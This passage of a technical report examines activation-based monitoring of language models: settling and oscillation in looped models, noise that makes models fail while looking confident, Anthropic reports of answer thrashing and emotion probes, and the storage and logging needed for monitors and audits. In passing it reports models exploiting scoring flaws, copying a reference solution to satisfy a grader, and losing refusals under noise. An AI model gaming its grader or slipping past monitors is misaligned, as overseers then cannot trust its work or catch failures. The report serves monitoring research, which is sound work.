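A second measurement uses the output head to find the most likely next token after each iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues define a token's decision iteration as the first iteration from which this prediction no longer changes. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens were decided at the first iteration. In LoopUS, 33 percent were decided at the first iteration and 96 percent by the second. Huginn also started at 33 percent but took 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90 percent.

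A settled state is therefore not the same as a settled answer. About 80 percent of Ouro-1.4B's answer tokens were already final at the first iteration, but its state settled on fewer than a fifth of tokens. Huginn's state did settle, but its top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times along the way, compared with fewer than 0.9 times in every other model.

The gap arises because the top token depends only on which score is highest. The state can move a long way without changing the top token if that token leads by a wide margin, but a tiny movement can swap two tokens with scores of 5.00 and 4.98. Much of the change during the loop affects only the margins. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88 percent of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token was decided.

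Neither measurement is very useful for gauging difficulty. The number of top-token changes differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than 3 percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

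The early decisions are less impressive than they look, because many tokens in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them. The undecided tokens may include those that matter most, such as a digit in a sum. The iteration at which a token is decided can also be identified only afterwards, since the top token at the first iteration may still change.

### Stopping a loop early

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra iteration is another full pass through the block, so the delay per token and the memory that standard software uses for attention both grow in proportion to the number of iterations. If most answers are ready after one or two passes, stopping there could save a lot of time and memory.

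Ouro and LoopUS have exit gates, small trained outputs that signal when to stop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gates fired an average of 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the decision in runs of six, and LoopUS's gate fired an average of 16.6 iterations after it in runs of 20.

Running too many iterations can also reduce accuracy. The researchers had each iteration predict the next word of the prompt, where the right answer is known. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy rose from 53.4 percent at the first iteration to a peak of 60.5 percent at the third or fourth, then fell to 58.0 percent at the sixth. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking fell from 48.4 percent at the first iteration to 46.3 percent at the last. According to the paper's introduction, the Thinking models get worse with every iteration, but on two of the five datasets Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was most accurate at the fifth iteration. The test measures how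 well a model predicts a user's text, so a decline doesn't show that its reasoning gets worse.

Models that re-read their input at each iteration are safer to run for many iterations. One such model, Huginn, improved from 45.4 to 62.0 percent, with most of the gain by the tenth iteration. But it does need repeated iterations. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that Huginn solved none of a set of school mathematics problems with one iteration per token and about 35 percent with 32.

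The same paper tests a simple stopping rule that needs no trained gate. The software stops iterating when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities predicted by two successive iterations falls below 0.0005. The model scored 5.56 on a conversation benchmark with the rule and 5.63 without it, a small loss, though measured on only one benchmark. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more iterations than high-school mathematics. The number of iterations therefore varied with the type of question, although in the later study it did not vary with difficulty level.

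No fixed number of iterations suits every token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its state changes by less than 2 percent at every remaining iteration. By this test, tokens in the same text took very different numbers of iterations to converge, and tokens later in the text often took fewer than earlier ones.

Stopping early could also change the text in ways that these measurements don't capture. Olszowiec and colleagues always ran the full loop, so each token could draw on fully processed states of earlier tokens. With early stopping, some of those states would be less refined, and errors could build up over a long answer. A monitor would also lose information, because a probe trained on the sixteenth iteration has no input when the loop stops at the fourth.

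### Confident and broken

Olszowiec and colleagues also tested how the loops cope with damage. They added random noise to the starting state, compared the answers with those from clean runs, and measured the noise relative to the state, so that at an amplitude of 1 the two vectors are equally long. (The main text says that the noise went into the last prompt token only. The formula in the appendix applies it to every prompt token, which fits the results better.)

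In the re-read models, noise fifty times the size of the state barely changed the rates of broken text and refusals. This is only limited evidence of robustness, because these loops start from random noise anyway. A fairer comparison with the carry loops would add the noise to the embedding that the re-read loops receive at every iteration.

Ouro answered normally up to an amplitude of 1. At an amplitude of 2, Ouro-1.4B refused 25 percent of the requests in three safety datasets, down from 73 percent in clean runs. The researchers read 73 answers in which a refusal seemed to have disappeared, but only 12 carried out the harmful request. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of the prompt, and 25 began to reason but never reached an answer.

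At 4, the text collapsed. Between 76 and 88 percent of the answers from the two base Ouro models were broken, and almost all the others had nothing to do with the prompt. The internal readings changed as follows:

| Reading in the base Ouro models | Clean runs | Amplitude 4 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.79–0.82 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Top token unchanged from first to second iteration, 1.4B | 79% | 88–95% |
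| Top token unchanged from first to second iteration, 2.6B | 88% | 86–96% |
| Attention of an answer token to itself | 28–29% | 6–15% |
| Attention to the first answer token, at the first iteration | 3–4% | 13–43% |
| Share of the states' variance along one direction | 9–11% | 21–41% |

The first three readings made the models look more confident and mostly more stable than usual while they produced garbage. A monitor that raised an alarm when confidence was low, or when the top token kept changing, would have missed the failure. Repetition is probably part of the reason, as it is for the low output entropy of written reasoning that loops.

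The exit gates were no better as a warning. In Ouro-2.6B, the gate exceeded its threshold on fewer tokens than usual, but in Ouro-1.4B it did so on more tokens at the fourth iteration. The average exit probability hardly changed in either model.

LoopUS shows that readings of the state can also fail. At amplitudes of 2 and 4, most of its answers were broken, but the size of its state was normal and its steps still shrank as they should. The state grew to between four and seven times its normal size only at an amplitude of 8. An alarm based on the size of the state or its steps would have missed the damage at 2 and 4.

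Attention and the concentration of the states are more promising signals for Ouro, but they are not yet monitors, because the figures are averages over many answers, with no alarm threshold or false-positive rate. A simple text rule might also be enough in many cases. The study used one to identify broken answers, mainly by checking whether more than half of the five-word sequences were repeats. Internal readings would add more for answers that are fluent but unrelated to the prompt. At an amplitude of 4, about half of the answers from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking were off topic but not broken.

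Noise this strong doesn't occur in normal use, so the experiment shows that a confident failure is possible but not how common it is. Much weaker noise left the readings at each iteration almost unchanged, but the text still diverged. At an amplitude of 0.25, the Ouro models chose the same first answer token as in the clean run for 92 to 98 percent of prompts. After 100 tokens the figure was 26 to 48 percent. The answers were about as fluent and relevant as in the clean run, so most of this divergence was probably rewording, although the researchers call it damage.

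### Orbits: computation or delay

Some states keep moving instead of settling. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* first reported this, plotting the paths of selected Huginn tokens along their main directions of movement. Many tokens converged to a point, but the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette went into an orbit, as did words such as "makes" and "thinks". The token "wrong" moved steadily in one direction, a pattern the paper calls a slider. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states.

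Huginn's developers suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic and that a slider could count iterations. Researchers had already found periodic patterns in ordinary transformers doing arithmetic. But Huginn's developers didn't intervene on the orbits or sliders, so both suggestions were guesses.

Orbits were rare. Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 iterations on a test set of school mathematics problems and classified every token. They found that 0.02 percent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt from the first report, which gives the model a thoughtful persona, the figure rose to 0.14 percent, and 2.8 percent of the problems contained at least one such token. Filler of the same length had a weaker effect, so the prompt's content matters as well as its length.

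These percentages include only large orbits. The classifier compares each state with the final one and labels the sequence a fixed point if the cosine similarity is at least 0.95 for nine-tenths of the iterations. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so a state that keeps circling within a narrower range is also labeled a fixed point. The researchers chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

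Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested what oscillation does to the computation. Close to a fixed point, they split the remaining deviation into an oscillating part $u$ and everything else, $e$:

$$u_{t+1} = S u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t$$

Here $e$ is the rest of the deviation, not the prompt embedding. The oscillating part $u$ disturbs $e$ through $B$, so $e$ can't settle before the oscillation fades. Suppose $u$ shrinks by 2 percent per step and $e$ would shrink by 10 percent per step on its own. The deviation would then take about 340 steps to fall to a thousandth of its size, compared with about 66 without the oscillation.

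Their models were small networks, with 7 to 27 million parameters, that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, rather than language models. In FPRM the oscillation flips from side to side at each step, and in HRM it is a slow spiral. The researchers waited until a run was close to a correct solution, removed the oscillating part of the state once, and let the original network continue. The median settling time, counted in passes through a single layer, fell from 218 to 162 in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, and the answers did not change. The effect on the rest of the state closely matched the prediction from the Jacobian, which strongly supports the proposed mechanism.

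The gain applies only to selected cases, since Park and Rusch kept only solutions where the slowest motion was an oscillation. "Oscillation" is also a slightly loose term for the motion in HRM. The spiral turns about 4 degrees per step, so a full turn takes about 90 steps, and a typical run settles before completing one.

But oscillation can be useful. In a second experiment, the researchers halved the alternating part of every update in FPRM. When they started before the answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.6 to 13.1). When they started afterwards, it didn't change. Removing the same amount of movement from a direction that doesn't oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8). The two intervals overlap, so the oscillation may not matter more than other movement of the same size.

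Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different stages of a run. Oscillation can contribute to the answer early on, then merely delay the end of the run once the answer is fixed. If so, an alarm on every oscillation would flag useful work, and suppressing oscillation from the start could make the model less accurate.

Park and Rusch deal with this by building a new model, QRR, in which part of the state can rotate without affecting the output. The stopping rule ignores this rotation and waits for the rest to settle. These are the results on hard Sudoku puzzles:

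| | FPRM | QRR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stopped by themselves | 100% | 98.0% |
| Median step at which they stopped | 122 | 27 |
| Wrong answers among runs that stopped | 8.9% | 0.1% |

FPRM settled on every Sudoku puzzle but was wrong on almost one in eleven, so a settled state can still be a wrong answer. Settling was a much better sign of a correct answer in QRR. Its accuracy over all puzzles was 97.9 percent, and nearly all of its correct answers came from runs that settled, so a run that never settled was almost certainly wrong. On mazes with a single solution, the two models performed about equally well, and QRR took slightly longer to settle. QRR also differs from FPRM in other ways, such as carrying momentum from step to step, so its gain on Sudoku doesn't come only from ignoring the rotation.

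### How far the findings carry

The eight language models have between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters, and the percentages do not reliably predict results for larger models. Within the Ouro family, the share of settled tokens was under a fifth in the smaller model and over nine-tenths in the larger one, which is less than twice the size. The difference may not be due to size itself, because the larger model also has twice as many layers in its loop.

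The link between re-reading and settling is more likely to carry over to models of other sizes. It follows from how deviations shrink, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and it appeared in models that differed in little else. The resistance to noise is less certain to carry over, because the carry and re-read models also differ in their training and starting states.

Other looped designs could behave differently. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists models that developers converted from ordinary transformers, models that send tokens to different specialist subnetworks, and models that generate text by gradually removing noise. The attractor models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) iterate until the remaining change is small. Every run of those models that ends normally has settled by design, so testing for settling would give a monitor very little information. The number of iterations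 needed might be more informative.

Most language models don't repeat layers, so the settling results don't apply to them. But confidence can fail as a monitor in any language model, because every language model produces next-token probabilities and can give a high probability to the wrong text. Operators of ordinary models should therefore test a confidence monitor on fluent but irrelevant answers and on repetitive text before relying on it.

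## Case reports of models that switch between two answers

A model that doesn't repeat its layers can still oscillate between answers as it writes. The best-documented example comes from the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer, writes a different one, notices the mistake and then makes it again.

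### One transcript

The published example is a geometry problem about the area of a triangle, S. The model had reduced it to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

which gives S = 24. It wrote 48 and put a check mark next to it. Then it multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, confirmed this, and gave 48 as its final answer. It remarked that it kept writing 48 by accident, and wrote 48 again. It corrected this to 24 in capital letters, went back to 48, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. After one more switch to 24 and back, it announced that it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed. The reply to the user contained the correct derivation, ending in S = 24, followed by a final answer of 48.

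If each stated answer counts as a step, this is an oscillation that never dies out. Unlike in the statement loops that LoopBench provokes, the model doesn't repeat the same sentences, so a rule that counts repeated phrases in the text could miss the oscillation.

### Causes and frequency

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems whose answers were labeled incorrectly. The label for this problem was apparently 48, so the model had earned more reward in training for writing 48 than for writing 24. It seems to have memorized the wrong answer while still being able to calculate the right one.

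Two readings of the model's internal state support this explanation. An attribution graph, which maps the features that contributed to an output, traced the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. For a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. These descriptions can include invented details, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview warns, but the attribution graph also points to 48. Suppressing the "say 48" feature and checking whether the model then writes 24 would be a stronger test.

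Both readings come from the model's processing of the problem statement, before it writes any answer. Neither would make a good alarm by itself, because similar readings probably appear whenever a model has memorized a correct answer. The warning sign is a conflict between the memorized answer and the calculated one, and a monitor can't detect that until the model has done the calculation.

The graph shows why 48 appears, but not why the model keeps switching between answers. One plausible reason is that a transformer can't delete a token it has already written. Once 48 is in the text, later states can compare it with the calculation and produce a correction, but the same memorized number interferes again the next time the model tries to write the answer.

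In Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, Anthropic also found thrashing on variable names in code, so wrong labels don't fully explain the behavior. Anthropic now thinks memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing. The model usually recovered and completed its task, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 percent of training transcripts, and that it was about 70 percent less frequent in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, as seems likely, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03 percent. The newer model may be more stable, but cleaner labels or a different mix of training problems could also explain the drop.

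Anthropic didn't expect thrashing to be at all common outside training, but something similar did occur. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes an early safeguard against using the model to develop rival language models. Prototypes altered the model's capabilities while it was running, and caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled thrashing, along with apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress with internal probes as well as external signs, and found no increase in the version it launched compared with the unmodified model. Running the same model with and without the safeguard allows a better comparison than a single transcript does. But the card gives no figures, so readers can't tell how well the probes agreed with the model's text.

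### What the internal readings showed

Anthropic looked for active sparse-autoencoder features in Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it used emotion vectors, which are directions found by comparing activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. It averaged the readings over 40 examples of thrashing.

| Reading | During thrashing | In other transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Panic and anxiety feature (Opus 4.6) | Active | Active in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress |
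| Feature for self-deprecating admissions of error (Opus 4.6) | Active in many cases | Usually active on admissions of misspeaking or mistyping |
| Frustration feature (Opus 4.6) | Active in some cases | Active when the model is stuck on a hard problem |
| "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" vectors (Mythos Preview) | Jump at the first wrong answer, stay high, return to baseline on recovery | No matched comparison |
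| "Safe", "content" and "calm" vectors (Mythos Preview) | Fall at the first wrong answer, stay low, then recover | No matched comparison |

None of the three features is specific to thrashing. In the comparison case for the frustration feature, Opus 4.6 was trying to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I. The feature was active even though the model wasn't switching between answers.

The panic feature was active, in a relevant context, in about 0.5 percent of Opus 4.6's training episodes. If one episode in 3,000 involved thrashing, then even if the feature was active in all of those, only about one in fifteen of the episodes where it was active would involve thrashing. The feature may still help find difficult episodes in general.

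The timing is clearer for the emotion vectors, which on average change when the model first writes the wrong answer. An alarm based on them would therefore go off at the first error, not before it. That could still be sooner than a text rule that triggers only after several reversals. But a model may also write a wrong number once, correct it and carry on. If the vectors change just as much in that case, they can't be used to distinguish the start of thrashing from an ordinary slip.

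On average, the negative emotions rise, stay high and then fall, without alternating as the answers do. Averaging over 40 transcripts would hide any alternation, because the switches come at different moments in each. A more direct test would measure the "say 48" feature, or the output of a probe that separates the two answers, each time the model states an answer. Comparing activations two answers apart would then show whether the internal state alternates along with the text.

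### Similar traces in tasks that fail

Anthropic also tracked emotion vectors through two long failures in Mythos Preview. In one, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked within the first dozen or so attempts, while "desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated. "Sorry" rose towards the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

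In the other case, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts, fell when the model decided to prove only a trivial special case, and jumped again when the model briefly doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented its final proof, which was wrong. A return to calm readings therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct. Similarly, a looped model can settle on a wrong answer.

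These traces are running averages over 500 tokens for the inequality and 2,000 for the broken tool. If the averages cover only past tokens, an abrupt rise takes 250 tokens to reach half its height in the first trace and 1,000 in the second.

Anthropic writes that these vectors were sometimes elevated before undesirable behavior, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They might provide early warning, but testing this would require counting how often they rose without undesirable behavior following.

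### Later reports of changed answers

Later system cards from 2026 describe a broader behavior, in which the model keeps changing its answer because it hasn't settled on one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, includes a transcript of the model choosing which variants of "localhost" its code should accept. In the published excerpts, it declared its choice final four times and ended with the option it had started with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. The model changed its answer 30 times before committing to one.

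A judge model reads each transcript and counts it as showing this behavior if the tested model commits to an answer and then reverses it at least ten times. The rate exceeded 10 percent early in Opus 4.8's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) and never exceeded 4 percent in Opus 5's. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of the models measured.

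Even 4 percent is 400 times the estimated rate of thrashing, so a monitor should count the two behaviors separately. In the geometry problem the model had worked out the right answer but kept writing the wrong one, while in the probability problem it had good reasons for both answers. A monitor that only counted changes of answer would mostly find indecision, which may be reasonable if the question is ambiguous.

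Anthropic found that responses with many reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. It also estimated that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1 percent of the distress in Mythos 5.1's training, and that the rest came from tasks that were hard or hard to verify. Wrong labels may therefore matter a lot for thrashing but explain little of the distress overall.

All these rates come from written reasoning, so they would also fall if a model stayed just as undecided but stopped writing about it. Anthropic believes the decline during Opus 4.8's training was real, because it didn't penalize the model for expressing uncertainty or frustration. That is reasonable, but training can change how a model writes without directly penalizing what it expresses. Running an internal probe for uncertainty on the same transcripts would help check whether the model's uncertainty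 also fell.

### What the labels mean

A feature's name is a researcher's interpretation and can miss part of what the feature responds to. This problem is separate from the errors a sparse autoencoder makes in reconstructing the activation. Emotion vectors have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that in Mythos 5, a probe named "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution to satisfy its grader. The flag was useful, but the name would have been a poor guide to the problem.

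The readings also depend on what the model has already written. During thrashing it writes words like "AAGGH", which then affect its later internal states. A vector derived from stories about outraged characters would probably respond to such words even if the model were only copying them out. To separate the effect of the words from other causes, researchers could look at readings from before the first angry word, or replace the angry words with neutral ones and run the transcript through the model again.

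The labels also don't show whether the model feels anything. An active "outraged" vector is evidence that the model represents outrage, which it also has to do when it writes an angry character in a novel. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude. When interviewers asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing, it described the conflict as a plausible source of negative experience. Some of the interviewed copies had received drafts of the system card, so the model may have been interpreting the card's description of thrashing rather than reporting an internal state.

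### A blind search

The main weakness of the thrashing reports is how Anthropic chose the cases. It defined the behavior by what the model wrote, picked out examples, and then examined the model's internal states in them. This can show what the internal states are like during known cases, but not how many cases could have been found from the internal readings alone, or how many normal transcripts produce the same readings. Even the average over 40 examples doesn't show how many of them the readings would have identified, because a strong reaction in 25 and none in the other 15 could produce a similar curve.

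A fair test would search for the internal pattern in transcripts that nobody had selected by their text. Anthropic already has most of the tools. During Mythos Preview's training, it regularly sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature, including some for distress. It flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a comparison set, and a Claude model sorted them before people reviewed the most worrying ones. Signs of negative emotion sometimes led the researchers to badly framed tasks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. One probe, for anxiety, flagged a conversation with an abusive user in which the model's written reasoning stayed sympathetic. Researchers can use internal readings to find cases that look calm in the text, but the published examples don't include thrashing.

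The threshold would have to be much stricter than the 99th percentile. At the estimated rate, a million transcripts would contain about 100 cases of thrashing, but a rule that flags 1 percent of normal transcripts would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the rule caught every case, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent for half of the alarms to be correct.

The researchers would fix the pattern and the threshold in advance, for example a high "outraged" reading together with a low "calm" one for at least 50 tokens. People who couldn't see the readings would judge the flagged transcripts, and the researchers would separately search the text for missed cases. The comparison transcripts would include hard problems, single slips that the model corrected at once, and fiction with angry characters. To test for early warning, the researchers would compare the time of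 each alarm with the time of the first wrong answer and with alarms raised at random moments.

The most interesting transcripts would be those that show the internal pattern but no switching in the text. Some would be false alarms, and others might be conflicts that the model resolved without writing about them. Suppressing the memorized answer, as in the proposed test of "say 48", could help tell the two apart, because it should change the model's later states only where there was a conflict.

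## The memory needed to keep a history

A blind search for thrashing would need internal readings from about a million transcripts. Storing every activation from them is impractical, but storing one score per token takes very little memory. Most monitors store an amount between these two, and some don't need to keep a history at all.

### A full history in bytes

The size of a history is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{steps} \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

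where the width is the number of entries in the residual stream. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Assistant Axis experiments, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and usually runs with two bytes per number. Each token therefore produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.31 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens produces 131 GB, nearly as much as the model's own weights (141 GB). One layer of the same conversation takes 1.64 GB, and one four-byte score per token takes 0.4 MB.

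A transformer already keeps one kind of history, the key-value cache. The cache stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token at every layer, so that the software doesn't have to recompute them each time attention reads them. Llama 3.3 70B has eight key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, according to Meta's published dimensions. The cache therefore holds 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per layer and token, a quarter of the residual stream's 8,192. It takes 33 GB for 100,000 tokens, and a full history would add four times as much. The ratio depends on the design. If each of the model's 64 attention heads had its own keys and values, as in older transformers, the cache would be twice the size of the full history.

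*H-Probes* (2026) reports that extracting states while a model writes significantly increases memory use and running time, especially for long outputs. A live monitor can avoid much of this by processing each activation immediately and then discarding it. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a monitor that passes activations to its probes through short queues. With eight small neural-network probes running alongside the model, no queue ever held more than one waiting activation. If a probe is slower than the model, its queue fills up, and the software has to drop activations or make the model wait. Dropped activations are a particular problem for cycle detection because they can make the monitor's step count wrong, so that it compares the wrong pairs of states.

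### Ways to shrink the history

These are sizes for the same 100,000 tokens, with two bytes per number unless the table gives another precision:

| What the monitor stores | What this keeps | Size | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers | The full history | 131 GB | Every token |
| One layer | Every state at that layer | 1.64 GB | Every token |
| One layer, one byte per number | The same states, more coarsely | 0.82 GB | Every token |
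| One layer, every tenth token | Slow changes | 164 MB | Every tenth token |
| One layer, random projection to 256 numbers | Approximate distances between states | 51 MB | Every token |
| One layer, averaged over sentences of 35 tokens | Changes from sentence to sentence | 47 MB | Every sentence |
| One layer, last 200 states | The recent past in full | 3.3 MB | Nothing |
| One four-byte score per token | The history of one property | 0.4 MB | Every token |
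| CUSUM of that score | The current evidence for a change | 4 bytes | Nothing |

The savings multiply. A random projection of each sentence average to 256 one-byte numbers takes only about 0.7 MB.

The simplest way to save memory is to store fewer layers, since many probes read only one. Storing the state only at every tenth token preserves slow drift but can hide cycles. A state that alternates between two values from one token to the next would appear constant, because ten is even and every sample lands on the same value. Storing an average for each sentence can hide cycles within a sentence, but it suits loops that span several sentences.

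Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts the storage in half. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training interpretability tools, combines one-byte numbers with ordinary data compression and reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6. One byte can represent only 256 levels, so the library also stores a scale factor for each layer. Very large entries are a risk with this method, because if one of them sets the scale, entries less than about 1/250 of its size become zero. Khatri (2026) notes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that residual streams contain a few such large entries.

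A random projection multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix of random numbers with far fewer rows than columns. With 256 rows, the distance between two states typically changes by only about 4 percent, whatever the original width. Readings along a single direction are less accurate, with a typical error of about 6 percent of the activation's whole length. That error can be larger than the reading itself if the direction accounts for only a small part of the activation. It is therefore better to compute known scores from the full activation first and use the random projection only for comparing states.

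*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead keeps distances to fixed examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method joins the activations from all 32 layers into one vector of 131,072 numbers, then keeps only the angles between this vector and the corresponding vectors for 300 or 600 reference texts. On two safety datasets, probes that read 600 angles had average AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary probes that read one full layer.

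The drawback of a running statistic such as CUSUM is that it can't be used later to recover the scores that went into it or to calculate a different score.

### The buffer needed to find a cycle

A monitor that compares each state with the one $k$ steps earlier has to keep about $k$ states in memory, because it needs $h_{t-k}$ at step $t$, $h_{t-k+1}$ at step $t+1$, and so on. After each comparison, it can overwrite the oldest state with the newest, so the buffer stays the same size.

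Detecting cycles of up to 200 tokens in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B requires a 3.3 MB buffer, or 0.1 MB if a random projection first reduces each state to 256 numbers. Checking every cycle length up to 200 takes 200 comparisons per token.

The monitor can use less memory by storing only one state at a time. It saves a new reference state every $k$ steps and compares each state that follows with it. If the states start to repeat with a period of $k$ or less, the monitor finds a match within about $2k$ steps, compared with $k$ steps for the full buffer. But it finds fewer matches, and a single match may only mean that the same word has come up again. In a perfect cycle of period $k$, the full buffer gives a match at every step, while the single reference gives one per cycle.

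### Storing activations or replaying the text

Saving only the text of 100,000 tokens takes 0.4 MB, at four bytes for each token's number in the vocabulary. That is about 330,000 times less than the full history. The operator can recover the activations by running the text through the model again. This replay takes extra compute, but it is faster than the original generation because every token is already known and the model can process many of them in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the typical speed at three to five times that of generation.

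At rough prices, replaying a conversation is cheaper than storing its full history. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports storing 413.69 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, or at most 2.4 cents per gigabyte. At that price, storing the full history of a 100,000-token conversation costs up to $3.20 a month, and storing one layer costs up to 4 cents. One replay takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, nearly half of them for attention, and costs about 6 cents on accelerators that manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $3 an hour. Storing the full history would therefore be cheaper only if someone needed it dozens of times a month. The costs are much closer for a single layer, since storing it for six weeks costs about as much as one replay.

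Replay also lets researchers try a new probe or examine a layer that nobody was monitoring at the time. However, it can't provide a live alarm, and the operator has to keep the old weights. While a conversation is still in progress, the operator can recover a few states with less compute. The key-value cache already covers the earlier tokens, so recovering one token's activations takes a pass over that token alone.

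### Numerical noise

A replay doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of texts it processes together. In September 2026, Khatri measured how much this affects probes. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes and three numerical formats. It trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to recognize spam.

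The noise had little effect on the probes' verdicts when the input was fixed. At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or format changed 0.076 percent of the verdicts, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. In bf16, a common two-byte format, changing the batch size moved the activations by roughly 1 percent of their length. With four-byte numbers, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

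Generating the text again is much less reliable. The models always picked the most probable token, so every run would have produced the same text without rounding differences, which can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher. In bf16, runs that differed only in batch size chose a different first token in 2.1 percent of cases, and their texts had diverged by token 20 in 25 percent. At token 20, 12.9 percent of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent where it had stayed the same.

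Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At token 20, 2.76 percent of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average because gains and losses mostly canceled out. Comparing verdicts case by case is therefore a better check of a monitor's stability than comparing accuracy.

Real monitoring is probably more sensitive than these tests suggest, because the outputs were only 20 tokens long, the batches were small by commercial standards, and film reviews and spam are fairly easy to classify. If texts kept diverging at the same rate, about three-quarters of the bf16 runs would have diverged by token 100. Even identical settings can produce different text. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reran the same model with the same seed and input, and the tokens matched in only 16 of 20 cases.

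The noise affects monitors that rely on nearest neighbors more than it affects probes. When Khatri changed the batch size in bf16, the overlap between each state's ten nearest neighbors before the change and after it was 95 percent at the prompt and about 45 percent at token 20. Cycle detectors are less affected, but if the batch size changes between two visits to the same state, the readings can differ by about 1 percent of their length, so a stricter threshold than that would miss real loops.

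### What to log for an audit

The most important record for an audit is the exact sequence of token IDs, including those for the system prompt, hidden reasoning and tool results. Saving the prompt and regenerating the reply later isn't enough. Even saving the reply's plain text may not be enough, because the same words can split into tokens in more than one way. Khatri's software hadn't saved the tokens, and Khatri recovered them from stored output scores at only four positions, so the exact point where two texts diverged remained unknown.

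To replay the text under the original conditions and check the monitor's verdict, an auditor also needs:

- the version of the weights, the numerical format, the software version, the type of accelerator and the batch size;
- the part of the conversation that the model could read at each step, in case compaction had replaced older text with a summary;
- any change that the software made to the activations, such as activation capping;
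- for a looped model, the number of iterations and any random starting state;
- the monitor's layer, token positions, weights and threshold, and the score it gave at the time.

The numerical format can make recorded states unusable. Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed in fp16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504, and this ruined every state Khatri had recorded from the middle layer onwards.

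The saved tokens already contain the result of the sampling, so a replay doesn't require the random seed or the sampling settings, such as temperature. They are still needed to check whether the model really generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues make this check by recomputing each choice of token with the original seed. When the provider has used the model and settings it claims, over 98 percent of the tokens match.

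A compact fingerprint of the activations can help confirm that a replay matches the original states. Karvonen and colleagues put existing fingerprints at 5 to 20 bytes per token, or 0.5 to 2 MB for 100,000 tokens. Their version uses random projections and takes 25 to 75 percent less space. A fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, since a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and record the resulting fingerprint.

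### Private text in stored activations

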